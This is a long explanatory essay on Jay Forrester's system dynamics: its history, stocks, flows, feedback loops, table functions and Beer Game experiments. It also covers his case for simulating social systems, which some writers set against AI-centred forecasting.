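# Jay Forrester's system dynamics as an alternative to AI-centred forecasting

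## What is system dynamics, and what is it being weighed against?

System dynamics is a method of simulating companies, cities and whole societies on a computer. A modeller writes down what accumulates in a system (people, factories, pollution), what makes each of those quantities rise or fall, and how they affect one another. The computer then calculates how the system changes over time. Jay Forrester, an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded the field after he moved to MIT's management school in 1956. Most people who know the method know it from *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book that used such a model to study how long population and industry could keep growing.

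System dynamics now figures in an argument about what people who want to guide the long-term future should study. Many of them study AI itself, including how fast it will improve, when it will outdo the best human experts, and how likely it is to end in disaster. A much smaller number would rather put the effort into macrosocial models, which represent a whole society and show how people and institutions react to what others do to them. They name Forrester as their forerunner. He argued that governments should simulate social systems before intervening in them, and he distrusted technical fixes, but other people later added the claim that such work should come before work on AI.

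### From gun mounts to management

Forrester grew up on a Nebraska cattle ranch and came to MIT as a graduate student in 1939. He joined the Servomechanisms Laboratory, which built controls for radar antennas and gun mounts. A servomechanism on a gun mount measures where the gun is pointing, compares that with where it should point, and drives the motor until the two match. Engineers call this feedback. In *Jay Forrester SM ’45 (Part 1)*, an InfiniteMIT interview for MIT's 150th anniversary, Forrester recalled that he and his colleagues thought of feedback as a property of physical equipment and had not noticed that it applied to "everything that was going on around us".

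After the war, Forrester set out to build a flight simulator precise enough to show how an aircraft would handle before it was built. An analog computer could not do the job, so his group designed a digital one, Whirlwind, and the project's purpose shifted from simulation to military command. Whirlwind's weak point was memory, because the storage tubes his engineers had made cost about $1,000 each, held about 1,000 bits and lasted about a month. Forrester replaced them with magnetic cores, small pieces of ceramic that store a one or a zero in the direction of their magnetism. The first bank went into Whirlwind around 1953, and core memory remained the industry standard for two decades, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Many Careers of Jay Forrester*. Whirlwind became the basis of SAGE, the air-defence system for North America. SAGE had 35 control centres, each with 80,000 vacuum tubes,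 and was in service for about 25 years, according to Forrester's 1989 speech *The beginning of system dynamics*.

An admirer, Bowery (2026), writes in *The Foundation World Model That Might Have Been*, a thread on a small internet forum, that Forrester "sacrificed his computer career" for his world modelling. Forrester himself gave InfiniteMIT three reasons for the move. He thought the pioneering days of computers were largely over by 1956. A reorganisation at Lincoln Laboratory, the MIT laboratory that housed the SAGE work, had put him in a position he did not much care for. And MIT's president, James Killian, mentioned the new management school to him while they were showing visitors around. In the 1989 speech he left out the reorganisation and added that he was already a manager, running an operation worth several billion dollars. He did not mention wanting to rescue society in either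 account. He arrived at the school with a year free to work out why he was there, fourteen years before his world model.

Managers at General Electric could not understand why their household-appliance plants in Kentucky worked three shifts, seven days a week, and then laid off half the workforce three or four years later. Forrester asked how the company made its hiring and inventory decisions. He then ruled a notebook page into columns for inventory, order backlog, employees and production, and calculated the figures by hand, week by week. Employment could swing up and down even when he held incoming orders constant, so the company's own rules were enough to cause the problem without a business cycle. He considered that page the beginning of system dynamics.

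### The basic vocabulary

Forrester never found a definition of system dynamics that satisfied him, and compared being asked for one to being asked to define medicine. His working definition was computer simulation of how things change through time. The field's distinctive feature, described in MIT News' *Surviving without growing*, is that practitioners look for the causes of change in a system's internal feedback loops.

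A *stock* is a quantity that accumulates, and a *flow* is the speed at which a stock fills or drains. The water in a bathtub is a stock, and the water running in from the tap and out through the drain are flows. Forrester's older terms were "level" and "rate". In the anniversary interview, InfiniteMIT's *Jay Forrester SM ’45 (Part 2)*, he maintained that a system contains only these two kinds of variable. He pointed out that accountants had already made the distinction, since a balance sheet lists a company's stocks and a profit-and-loss statement lists its flows. The distinction is simple, but people still get it wrong. When the tap is turned down, the bath keeps filling as long as more water comes in than goes out.

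A stock can influence its own flows. Somebody filling a glass watches the water rise and closes the tap as it nears the brim, so the water level controls the inflow. This is a *balancing loop*, in which a change feeds back to counteract itself. In a *reinforcing loop*, a change feeds back to enlarge itself. Population growth is the standard example, because more people have more children, who grow up and have children of their own. At 3 percent a year, the rate Forrester used as his illustration, a population doubles about every 23 years.

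A *delay* is the time between an action and its effect. A bather in a cold shower, for example, turns the handle, feels no change, turns it further, and is scalded a few seconds later. The bather is part of a balancing loop with a sensible goal, but the lag in the pipe makes the loop overshoot. Delays of the same kind in the manufacturing process helped to destabilise the Kentucky plants.

A variable is *endogenous* if the model's own loops produce it, and *exogenous* if the modeller feeds it in from outside as an assumption. In a model of a heated house, the indoor temperature is endogenous and the weather is exogenous. General Electric's managers attributed their layoffs to the business cycle, an exogenous explanation, while Forrester worked out an endogenous one on his notebook page. The modeller's choice of what to leave out matters because whatever stays outside the model cannot respond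 to anything that happens inside it.

### From factories to the world

Forrester set out the method in *Industrial Dynamics* (1961), which dealt with companies. *Urban Dynamics* (1969) grew out of meetings with John Collins, a former mayor of Boston, and people Collins knew from the city's politics and business. That book led to an invitation to a meeting in Berne in June 1970 of the Club of Rome, a group founded by the Italian industrialist Aurelio Peccei to discuss the problems of the whole planet. Within weeks Forrester had a first world model ready for the group's executive committee, and in June 1971 he published a version, now known as World2, in *World Dynamics*. He expected perhaps 200 readers, but three weeks later the London *Observer* reviewed the book on its front page. The Club meanwhile backed a larger study at MIT that used a bigger model, World3. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows,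 Jørgen Randers and William Behrens presented it in *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which was updated in 1992 and 2004. Forrester was not a co-author, although *Computation and the Human Predicament*, in American Scientist, identifies him as the principal architect of the modelling scheme. Researchers still study the model. Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker (2025), in *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model*, consider whether it can help to show how computing, including the data centres that AI demands, affects the planet's resources.

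### Scenario runs and forecasts

A forecast states what will happen, while a *scenario run* shows what follows if certain stated assumptions hold. Suppose a woman has $1,000 in the bank and spends $100 a month more than she earns. A scenario run shows that she will run out of money in ten months if she carries on. That remains true even if she stops overspending in the second month, which she may do because she has seen the result. A forecast that she will be broke by October would then be wrong.

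Dennis Meadows has insisted for decades that the scenarios in *The Limits to Growth* are not predictions. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2022), his interviewer remarked that industrial production in the book's "standard run" peaks in the early 2020s and asked him to explain the dynamics. Meadows first restated that the team had produced 13 scenarios. He said a single prediction was impossible and probably not very useful either. The standard run came from the first set of assumptions, and other assumptions gave other results. Forrester similarly judged a model of an economy by whether it generated business cycles and the occasional great depression, and whether it showed how they came about. He did not expect it to reproduce history year by year.

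This position is reasonable, but also convenient. It protects modellers from critics who mock one curve for missing a date, but it can protect a bad model just as well, since any mismatch with events can be attributed to an assumption that failed to hold. Readers with a policy to decide will still want to know which run is most likely, and a run labelled "standard" looks like an answer. Much of the later dispute over the world models is about which of the two standards to judge them by.

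### What AI-centred forecasting is

AI-centred forecasters treat the growth of AI capabilities as the main driver of the future and try to predict how fast it will go. They work from trends in computing power, data and algorithms to estimate when milestones will be reached and how likely catastrophe is. A prominent example is AI 2027, published in 2025. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a hostile essay, describes its centrepiece as a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and automates the entire economy in a year or two. The essay says this story differs from others like it because its makers presented it as a forecast based on rigorous modelling. Government policy decides whether the humans in the story survive, but the growth of capabilities still determines the pace of events. *The Limits to Growth*, by contrast, presented scenario runs, which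 the public read as forecasts.

### Who sets the two against each other

Forrester did not make this comparison himself. In the two-part anniversary interview he talked about computers, cities, schools, the CIA and the national debt, but not artificial intelligence. He did not mention it in MIT Technology Review's 2015 profile of him either, published the year before he died. In the profile he said his work on systems was "far more important than anything we've done in computers", but he was comparing two halves of his own career.

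The one surviving trace of Forrester's opinion of AI is second-hand. When Patrick Winston became director of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in the early 1970s, he asked senior people at the institute how to make it a great one. Winston (2016) recalled that Forrester spent 25 minutes explaining why MIT should not have such a laboratory at all. This is very thin evidence, because Winston wrote the account more than forty years later and could not remember Forrester's reason. Doubts about a laboratory in the 1970s would also have little bearing on whether to forecast AI now.

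The explicit contrast comes from later writers, and James Bowery draws it most sharply. He originally proposed a series of cash prizes for the computer program that best compresses a large body of data about society, on the theory that the shortest program able to reproduce the data exactly has captured the causes behind it. He presented the result as a successor to World3 and pitched it to the Future of Life Institute, a charity best known for its work on the dangers of AI, as the way to understand how power becomes concentrated. He complains that such institutions will not fund the science that would answer their own questions. Unlike Forrester, who drew mainly on the knowledge of experienced people, Bowery wants to use data to choose between models. He also differs from Forrester in having no objection to machine learning as a tool, and wants it used to study society. His thread mixes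 all this with political opinions far outside the mainstream, which has not helped the idea spread.

Jonas, Echo and colleagues make a milder objection from inside the AI debate in *Decision Engine For Modelling AI in Society*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They criticise forecasts that extrapolate from increasing computing power towards superintelligence as if the rest of society would stay the same. In their example, rising unemployment brings political pressure, new policies and new kinds of work, which alter the conditions the forecaster started from. Forrester would have recognised the point, but they propose a different remedy, agent-based simulation, which models many individual actors and lets the overall pattern emerge from their interactions.

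It is hard to find anyone among Forrester's successors who treats AI as a rival subject. At MIT, Gould's *Artificial Intelligence* (1985) was already exploring AI as a tool for system dynamics. The Club of Rome, which initiated the world models, has not dismissed AI either. On its blog, Heinonen's *All We Need Is Futures Resilience* (2023) revisited *The Limits to Growth* and named climate change and artificial intelligence as two existential risks that "stand tall".

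## How does a system dynamics model work, step by step?

Forrester's notebook page on the General Electric plants was a simple system dynamics model. Modellers now use computers and a more orderly procedure, but the arithmetic is the same, and a small example is easy to do by hand.

### From a problem to a diagram

A study normally begins with a graph of whatever is going wrong, such as employment at a plant over ten years. The modeller then tries to build a model whose own feedback loops produce a curve of that shape. The problem can be hard to identify. In *Social Systems Analysis*, a report for the Science Council of Canada, Forrester (1970) imagined asking a company president what his problem was and hearing that he needed to train better managers. That is a solution, and the president has not said what problem it would solve.

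The modeller then talks to people who work in the system, as Forrester did for *Urban Dynamics*, to learn what information they see and how they make decisions. Forrester (2009) defended these interviews in *Some Basic Concepts in System Dynamics* with a thought experiment. If everyone in a company left one morning and were replaced by newcomers who could read but had no experience, with only the written instructions to guide them, there would be chaos, so most of what keeps the company going must be in people's heads. This is a good reason to interview people but a weaker reason to believe what they say about their own decisions, since someone can run a stockroom for years by a rule she would describe wrongly.

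The modeller must also decide where the model stops. Forrester's principle was to include the fewest components that could generate the behaviour on their own. His model of a city left out suburbs, which many critics blamed for urban decay, yet the simulated city still grew, stagnated and decayed. In *What Jay Didn't Tell Us*, an account of Forrester's working habits, Richardson, a veteran of the field, considers the narrow boundary the key to that study. Forrester's group at MIT later added a suburb and reported that the conclusions held. Even so, the model shows only that suburbs are not necessary for decay. They may still have done much of the damage in a particular real city.

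Many modellers next sketch the loops as words joined by arrows. According to Richardson, Forrester never worked out a model that way and always began with the stocks. A scholar who publishes four articles a year has a growing stock of publications, even though the flow is constant. In a chain of words and arrows with no stock, a constant input gives a constant output, so nothing changes unless something outside disturbs it. A system also needs at least two stocks to oscillate, so a sketch that omits one can hide the reason for a cycle.

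### The core equation

One equation moves every stock forward in time:

stock(t + dt) = stock(t) + dt × (inflow − outflow)

Here t is the current time and dt is a short step of time. If a bath holds 80 litres, gains 10 litres a minute and loses 4, it will hold 86 litres after a minute. The computer works out the new stocks, uses them to recalculate the flows, and repeats the process for the next time step.

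The modeller's main work is writing the rules for the flows, which describe how people or physical processes respond to the state of the system. Forrester let flows depend only on stocks, never directly on other flows. Sterman (2015) gives a practical reason in *Booms, Busts, and Beer*, a chapter on supply chains. No company can observe its sales rate at a single instant. It has to add up sales over a day or a week, so managers who think they are reacting to a flow are reacting to an accumulated total. The rules also have to make sense in extreme conditions. For example, a shop with far too many goods can stop ordering, but it usually cannot order a negative amount.

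Mathematicians would write the same model as differential equations, which state how fast each stock is changing. Forrester called these "difficult, confusing, weak, and unrealistic". His main objection was that they muddle cause and effect. Water running into a glass makes the level rise, but defining the flow as the rate of change of the level makes the level seem to come first. Forrester had met MIT students who argued that water ran from the tap because the level in the glass was rising. Integration, the mathematical name for accumulation, treats the flow as the cause, and a child who has filled a glass already understands it. He believed that schools could use it to teach complex systems without calculus.

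Forrester's step-by-step equations differ little mathematically from differential equations. WorldDynamics, an online listing of World2's equations, gives the change in population as a differential equation, births minus deaths. Dawes (2023), in *Computational modelling and sustainable development*, notes that both system dynamics and the mathematical theory of dynamical systems deal with nonlinear differential equations, which a computer must solve in small steps. Forrester's form is easier to teach, and a factory manager can check it line by line. He pointed out that people could act out a model without a computer, each following one written rule, with five minutes standing for a week or a year.

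### A stockroom that overshoots

A stockroom holds 50 units, and its manager wants 100. Every week she orders one fifth of the gap. In this first version, nothing leaves the stockroom and orders arrive within the week. Her first order is for 10 units, which brings the stock to 60. The gap is now 40, so she orders 8. The stock rises to 68, then 74.4, and approaches 100 smoothly. This is a balancing loop, because she orders less as the stock grows.

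The size of dt affects the numbers slightly. If she followed the same ordering rule but recalculated twice a week, she would have 59.5 units after the first week, and with an infinitely small step she would have 59.1. Richardson mentions a working limit for dt of between a quarter and a tenth of the model's shortest time constant, which is roughly how long the fastest stock takes to adjust. The shortest time constant here is five weeks, so a one-week step is acceptable.

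Now suppose that deliveries take five weeks and that the manager looks only at her shelves, ignoring goods on order. She cannot send anything back. The shelves hold 50 units through week 5, so she orders 10 units in each of the six weeks from week 0 to week 5. The goods then start to arrive, and the stock climbs by 10 a week until it reaches 100 in week 10. She stops ordering, but 30 units are still on their way. The stock reaches 110 in week 11 and peaks at 130 in week 15, because she has bought 80 units to fill a gap of 50.

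| Week | No delay | Five-week delay, goods on order ignored | Five-week delay, goods on order counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 83.6 | 50 | 50 |
| 6 | 86.9 | 60 | 60 |
| 10 | 94.6 | 100 | 83.6 |
| 11 | 95.7 | 110 | 86.9 |
| 15 | 98.2 | 130 | 94.6 |
| 20 | 99.4 | 130 | 98.2 |

The last column shows the same delay with a different ordering rule. The manager now subtracts goods on order before she calculates the gap, and the stock no longer overshoots. It follows the smooth path of the first run, five weeks late. Her decision to hold 100 units started the process, but the delay and her original ordering rule together caused the earlier overshoot, without any influence from outside the stockroom.

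The stock stays at 130 only because nothing ever leaves. Suppose instead that customers take 4 units a week, earlier orders are already bringing in 4 a week, and the manager orders 4 units plus one fifth of the gap. If she still ignores goods on order, the stock again peaks at 130. It then drops to 88 in week 30 and rises to about 107 in week 42, and the swings gradually die away. Somebody who saw only the stock figures might look for a cycle in demand, even though demand is constant.

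Outside events can still trigger such a process. In a simulation by Sterman, customers permanently raise their orders from a manufacturer by 20 percent, and about four weeks later the firm is starting 42 percent more production than before. It has to replace the goods it shipped while production was catching up, and it wants a larger inventory. The managers in that run do keep track of unfinished goods, and production settles down without repeated swings. Sterman concludes that delays inevitably amplify a change in demand to some extent, while the repeated swings come from how people make decisions.

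The careless manager is realistic. Croson, Donohue and colleagues (2012), in *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, had students play the Beer Distribution Game, in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order from the next in line. Customers bought exactly 4 cases a week, and the experimenters told the players this and quizzed them on it beforehand. Each player could have minimized costs by ordering 4 cases every week, but none of the ten teams stayed close to that. Excluding two extreme teams, the factories ordered an average of 19 cases a week, and their largest orders averaged 215. The researchers estimated each player's ordering rule and found that the median player took account of only 8 percent of the goods already on order.

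Croson and colleagues ran two more experiments, announcing the best rule to everyone in one and replacing a player's three partners with computers programmed to follow it in the other. The swings became much smaller, but the median player still counted only 10 and 14 percent of the goods on order, respectively. The improvement suggests that people also ordered extra because they did not trust their teammates, and several players in the first experiment said so. The players were students playing for at most $25, so the figures may not apply to professional buyers. The experiment does rule out changing demand as the explanation.

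### Table functions

In the stockroom manager's rule, doubling the gap doubles the order. Many relationships in a society do not follow a straight line like this, so a modeller represents them with a *table function*, a curve that shows how one variable depends on another. The modeller often draws the curve by judgement, entering a few points that the computer joins with straight lines.

World2 uses them throughout. Its yearly deaths are the population times a normal death rate, times four multipliers for food, material living standards, crowding and pollution. A table function supplies each multiplier. WorldDynamics lists the points for pollution:

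| Pollution compared with 1970 | 0 | 10 times | 20 times | 30 times | 40 times | 50 times | 60 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death rate multiplied by | 0.92 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.8 | 9.2 |

Pollution at 20 times its 1970 level doubles the normal death rate, and at 60 times it multiplies the rate by a little over nine. At 25 times, the computer takes the midpoint between the multipliers for 20 times (2.0) and 30 times (3.2), which is 2.6.

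Nobody had ever lived in a world 60 times as polluted as that of 1970, so Forrester had no global data from which to draw the upper end of this curve. World2 has 22 such tables. Dawes reports that critics considered any quantitative use of the world models extremely speculative because nobody could reconstruct the curves from evidence. He adds that Forrester knew it might be wrong to multiply the four effects together as if they were independent. Forrester hoped the model would not reach conditions in which this mattered.

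Drawing the curve anyway is defensible, because leaving it out assumes that pollution never kills anyone, however bad it gets. That assumption is less plausible than any point in the table. Once the curve is on paper, a toxicologist can object to it and draw another. But these arguments only justify using table functions to state an opinion, and running that opinion through a computer does not make it better founded.

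### How control passes from one loop to another

Curved relationships between variables, and flows that multiply the effects of two stocks, let a model's behaviour change while its equations stay the same. At any moment, one feedback loop may influence a stock's direction more than the others do, which modellers call *loop dominance*.

A population with 4 births and 2 deaths a year for every 100 people grows by 2 percent a year. Births form a reinforcing loop and deaths a balancing one, since a larger population has both more births, which add to it, and more deaths, which reduce it. The population grows because the birth loop is stronger. Suppose this growth increases pollution, which raises the death rate according to World2's pollution curve, while everything else stays constant. When pollution reaches 20 times its starting level, there are 4 deaths a year for every 100 people and growth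 stops. At 30 times, there are 6.4 deaths and the population shrinks by 2.4 percent a year. The birth rate has not changed, but the death loop is now stronger than the birth loop because the population's own growth increased pollution.

In a linear model, the net flow into each stock is a sum of the stocks, each multiplied by a fixed number. The feedback loops therefore have fixed strengths, and Richardson explains that such loops cannot replace one another as the dominant loop. Dominance can shift in the population model here because the effect of each additional person on deaths depends on another stock, pollution.

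A loop that takes over gradually can bring growth to a gentle stop, but decline requires something more, such as a delay. In World2, the time the environment takes to absorb pollution rises from less than a year, when there is hardly any pollution, to 20 years at 60 times the 1970 level. Pollution thus weakens the environment's ability to absorb it, and deaths stay high after the population has begun to fall. Modellers call this pattern *overshoot and collapse*, meaning growth past a sustainable limit followed by a steep fall, caused by delays and by the erosion of the limit itself.

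It is easy to tell which feedback loop drives the behaviour of a small model, but Richardson concedes that modellers have no definitive formal method for doing so in a large one. They switch off the loop they suspect, run the model again and see whether the behaviour changes.

### Running the model and changing a policy

The first run of a new model often gives nonsense, such as a negative number of students in a school, and the modeller goes back to correct the structure. Later surprises are harder to interpret because they may be errors or discoveries, and comparing them with real cases can help the modeller tell which. Forrester described a student whose model of insulin and glucose produced a result that had never appeared in the medical literature. Doctors who studied diabetes said they had once had a patient like that, but had always thought the measurements were wrong.

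Once the modeller trusts the model enough, policy experiments are simple. The modeller makes a *base run*, changes one number or rule, runs the model again and compares the curves. MIT's *Solutions to Assignment #14* (1999), from a self-study course, does this with World2. In the base run, a shortage of natural resources ends growth. Students then cut the normal use of resources by three quarters, to represent technology that reduces the need for them. Population and capital grow for longer, but pollution becomes the new limit. It passes 40 times its 1970 level, and the population falls to a sixth of its peak within 20 years.

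That run also shows how much a result can depend on a table function. When pollution reaches 40 times its 1970 level, the pollution curve alone multiplies the normal death rate by 4.8, so the size of the catastrophe depends on the part of the curve for which Forrester had the least evidence. The general lesson, that growth will run into the next limit if nobody slows it, depends much less on the curve's exact values. Forrester thought that in his models generally, structure mattered more than precise numbers. Someone choosing between policies may need the numbers too, because a mild pollution problem and the death of most of humanity call for different responses.

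### How it differs from other kinds of model

Econometricians estimate their models from statistics on the past. Forrester objected in 1970 that their equations were mostly linear, often linked one flow to another with no stocks in between, and had coefficients that described the system only as it behaved when the data were collected, whereas a policy is meant to change that behaviour. In the stockroom, the stock was always 50 and the order always 10 in weeks 0 to 5, so a statistician with only those records could not discover that orders depend on stock, while the manager could explain it in a sentence. Part of Forrester's complaint is out of date, since econometricians now have nonlinear methods. He also gave too little credit to statistical fitting, which provides a margin of error on each estimate and a way for new data to prove it wrong. Croson and colleagues found out how little attention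 their players paid to goods on order by fitting an equation to the players' decisions, and interviews probably would not have produced the 8 percent figure.

Agent-based models track individuals, unlike system dynamics models. A system dynamics model of an epidemic might have one stock of people who can catch the disease, another of people who have it and a third of people who have recovered, with everyone in a stock treated alike. An agent-based model can give each person a home, a job and a set of contacts, so it can show an outbreak dying out by chance in one town and taking off in another because of a single nurse who meets hundreds of patients. It is also better suited to facts that are either true or false. Dawes points out that system dynamics deals with quantities that vary continuously, and has more trouble with something like whether a country has nuclear weapons. But an agent-based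 modeller has many more rules to justify, must repeat each experiment many times to average out chance, and may struggle to explain a result. The extra detail would add nothing to a model of a stockroom with one manager, but it could matter a great deal in a model of the whole world. World2, for example, puts all of humanity into a single stock and so cannot show one region starving while another prospers.

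## Why did Forrester think understanding society matters more than new technology?

A model that puts all of humanity into one stock is crude, but Forrester compared his models with the debate and intuition that governments use instead, rather than with perfect models. He made this case to a US House subcommittee in October 1970, then turned his testimony into an essay, *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (Forrester, 1971), which he revised in 1995. The essay points out that nobody would send a spaceship to the moon without testing prototypes and simulating its path, and no company would put a new household appliance into production without laboratory tests, yet governments pass laws that change whole cities without any such testing.

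### The argument, premise by premise

Forrester did not number the steps of his argument, but it comes to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Every decision rests on some model. Nobody keeps a real company or country in their head, only selected ideas about it and about how its parts connect. Forrester called this unwritten picture a *mental model*. Lawmakers can choose which model to use, but they cannot choose to use none.
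2. People describe the structure of a system fairly well but misjudge the behaviour that follows from it. They know what they want, what information they see and how they act on it. They are usually wrong about what happens when everybody's actions interact.
3. A computer works out that behaviour reliably. Given a set of assumptions, it traces the consequences without error.
4. The information needed to build the model already exists, mostly in people's heads.
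5. Governments should therefore simulate a policy before they enact it.

The second premise came from his work with companies. When he put the managers' stated policies into a model, the model often produced the trouble they were complaining about. The managers had usually blamed something outside the firm. Because they believed their policies were the cure, they applied them harder after each setback.

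The usual objection in 1970 was that nobody knew enough about society to model it. Forrester asked why people who did not know enough to build a model should think they knew enough to redesign society by passing laws. This is a good answer to anyone who would launch a large programme on intuition alone, but a weaker one to someone who thinks we know too little to do either and would rather make one small change at a time and watch what happens.

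The third premise is true but narrow, because a computer removes doubt only about what a set of assumptions implies. Forrester admitted that the assumptions themselves might at first be no better than the ones in people's heads, but other people can read them once they are written into a model. In a committee meeting, he observed, each person argues from a different mental picture, and the pictures shift during the conversation without anyone noticing.

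He supported the fourth premise with rough arithmetic. In the anniversary interview for InfiniteMIT, he guessed that people's heads hold a million times as much information as books and newspapers, which in turn hold a million times as much as anyone has measured in numbers. Social scientists who build models only from statistics would then be using a millionth of a millionth of the available information. He gave these ratios "for the sake of discussion". Nobody has measured either of them, and it is not obvious what the unit would be. His underlying point is that a modeller who ignores everything without a number attached leaves out most of what runs an organisation. But the amount of information in people's heads does not help when two experienced managers remember the same factory differently. Statistics are useful in such a dispute because both managers can check them.

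Forrester argued that nobody can prove a model right, just as nobody can prove Ohm's law or the theory of relativity. People use them because they work in a range of situations. A social model only has to be better than what people would otherwise use, and he was sure he could build a better model of the economy than the one in congressmen's heads. He found it harder to persuade people to act on the results. Former students of his ran the computer maker Digital Equipment, but he never convinced its board that models worked. One member told him that the company had done well by following his advice, but only because he was a better manager than they were, according to strategy+business' *The Prophet of Unintended Consequences*.

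### Do people misjudge systems as badly as he thought?

Experimenters have tested the second premise more thoroughly than any other part of the argument. One test used the Beer Distribution Game, the supply chain that Croson and colleagues later studied. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, a working paper that the journal Management Science published in 1989, Sterman (1987) analysed games that MIT students and business executives played over four years. Each player began with 12 cases of beer, and paid 50 cents a week for every case in stock and a dollar for every case owed to a customer. Each player bet a dollar, and the team with the lowest costs won the pot. Players could not talk, and only the retailer saw what customers bought. Customers bought 4 cases a week at first and 8 a week from week 5 onwards.

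That single step produced large swings in every game. As stocks ran down, players ordered more, and the average player's backlog reached 35 cases, usually between weeks 20 and 25. When the beer arrived, the same players soon held about 40 cases. Orders grew at each link in the chain. Customers raised theirs by 4 cases a week, but the factories' orders rose from 4 to an average peak of 32.

To find out why, Sterman fitted a rule to each player's orders. It resembles the stockroom manager's rule, with allowances for expected sales and for goods on order:

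order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × goods on order)

The order cannot fall below zero. The number α is the share of the gap that the player tries to close each week, and β is the share of the goods on order that the player takes into account. A player with β = 0 ignores goods on order until they arrive, and so keeps ordering more to fill the same gap. The average β was 0.34, and only 5 of the 44 players took account of more than two thirds of their goods on order. On average, the rule explained 71 percent of the variation in orders.

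Sterman then used simulation to find the values of α and β that minimised costs, giving the rule only information that the players had. Both values came out at 1, and the real teams' costs were ten times those of the tuned rule. He also replaced the players with the rules he had fitted to them, which removed their week-to-week inconsistency but kept their mistakes, and costs fell by only about 5 percent. Nearly all of the possible gain would therefore come from a better policy, which a simulation could find in advance. This is the best evidence for Forrester's conclusion, but it has a serious limitation because nobody knows the structure of a city as exactly as Sterman knew the structure of the game.

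Sterman kept only 11 of 48 games, discarding the rest because of bookkeeping errors. This probably did not exaggerate the result, since players who made such errors are unlikely to have ordered more wisely. A more serious doubt is that most players could not see customer demand, so they had some reason to think it was fluctuating. Croson and colleagues removed that doubt by holding demand constant and telling every player so, and the swings persisted.

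But the game supports only half of the second premise. Most of Sterman's players blamed outside events for swings that their own orders had caused. That is a mistake about the system's structure, which Forrester thought people got roughly right. Players could have truthfully told an interviewer that they ordered more when their shelves emptied, but few could have said that they were ignoring two thirds of the beer on its way. An interviewer who relied on their accounts would have built the same omission into the model. This weakens the fourth premise, that the necessary information is already in people's heads.

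A second line of research reduces the problem to a single stock. In *Bathtub Dynamics*, Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000) gave graduate students at an elite university graphs of the water flowing into and out of a bathtub and asked them to sketch the amount in the tub. Fewer than half drew it correctly. In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) gave 173 MIT graduate students a graph of how many people entered and left a department store in each of 30 minutes. All had studied calculus, and 71 percent had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

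| Question | Correct answer | Share who got it right | Most common specific error |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did most people enter? | Minute 4 | 96% | |
| When did most people leave? | Minute 21 | 95% | |
| When were most people in the store? | Minute 13 | 44% | Minute 8, when the store was filling fastest (29%) |
| When were fewest people in the store? | Minute 30 | 31% | Minute 17, when it was emptying fastest (30%) |

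The third question can be answered without arithmetic, because the store fills as long as more people enter than leave and is therefore fullest where the two lines on the graph cross. Many students assumed that a stock rises and falls in step with its flow, which Cronin and colleagues call the correlation heuristic. People kept making this mistake in further experiments with fewer data points, different displays, other settings and more motivation. Most adults in an earlier experiment made a similar mistake about climate change, believing that the amount of greenhouse gas in the air would fall along with emissions. Humanity was emitting greenhouse gases at roughly twice the rate at which natural processes removed them, so the amount in the air would keep rising even if emissions fell somewhat.

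Jensen (2005), in *Balancing Bathtubs in Math Class*, broke the bathtub problem and a similar one about rabbits and foxes into their component skills and tested first-semester engineering students on them. Many students misunderstood some of the questions, so the wording may explain part of the failure in such studies. It can hardly explain the errors in the department store problem, where nearly everyone could read the graph. But an ungraded ten-minute exercise on paper is very different from running a government. A store manager who misplaced the peak on paper would still notice when the aisles were full. The studies show that intuition fails on systems far simpler than a society, but not how well experience, advisers and trial and error make up for it.

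### Three traps

Forrester thought people's mistakes about social systems followed a pattern, whereas random mistakes might partly cancel out. He described three traps.

Forrester's first reason was that social systems hardly respond to most of the policies people choose. People learn about cause and effect from simple systems. Someone who touches a hot stove is burned at once, in the place that touched it. In a society, the cause of a problem may lie years back and in a different part of the system, while something that merely accompanies the problem is close at hand and looks like the cause. People act on this apparent cause, and the system's feedback defeats the intervention, a tendency known as *policy resistance*. In one of Forrester's examples, a city improves one aspect of life and attracts newcomers until crowding or a shortage of jobs makes it no better than anywhere else. The strength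 of the resistance in this case depends on how readily people move, which somebody would have to measure.

The second trap involves the few points where a small change does have a large effect. Forrester thought that most people look for these points in the wrong places, and that anyone who finds one will probably change it in the wrong direction. For example, most people who want to relieve poverty would increase the world's food production and capital investment, but based on his model, he suggested restraining both. If intuition tends to get the direction wrong, then horror at a proposal to grow less food is no argument against it, and the model becomes the only guide. A wrong model could then do more damage than intuition, which at least makes people hesitate before doing something extreme.

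The third trap is a conflict between the short run and the long run. A policy that helps now usually does harm later, and one that helps later often makes things worse at first. Voters and shareholders notice the early effects, so governments and companies keep adding short-term remedies until none of them works. Forrester saw the financial crisis under way when InfiniteMIT interviewed him as an example. Lenders had earned immediate rewards for unwise mortgages, so he suggested paying managers for what they had done ten years earlier. By then he was saying that policies that are good in the short run are "almost always" bad in the long run. That is too strong, since vaccinating children protects them now and for decades, though Forrester might not have accepted this example because he counted public health among the causes of population growth.

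Later in the 1971 essay, Forrester listed the traps again but replaced the second with a different one, that suppressing a symptom in one place makes trouble break out somewhere else. His example was the World2 run in which technology succeeds in saving natural resources, which leads to a pollution crisis.

### The next great frontier

Forrester noted that more people were doubting technology could save them, and he thought their doubts were reasonable. But he blamed the way people managed machines, politics, economies and nature together, not technology itself. The most hopeful model run in his essay depended on cleaner and more economical technology, along with lower birth rates, less investment and less emphasis on food production. He wanted engineers to continue their work without expecting it to be enough.

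Forrester also thought that engineering had less need of pioneers, because science and technology had become an orderly and routine part of life. They were the latest in a series of frontiers, after exploring the globe, forming national governments and creating great literature. In *The Next Great Frontier*, published in The Systems Thinker, he argued that the next was understanding social and economic systems. To show how far this understanding lagged behind, he quoted the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who wrote that Aristotle could not have understood a page of modern physics, but Socrates would have had little trouble following most current discussions of human affairs.

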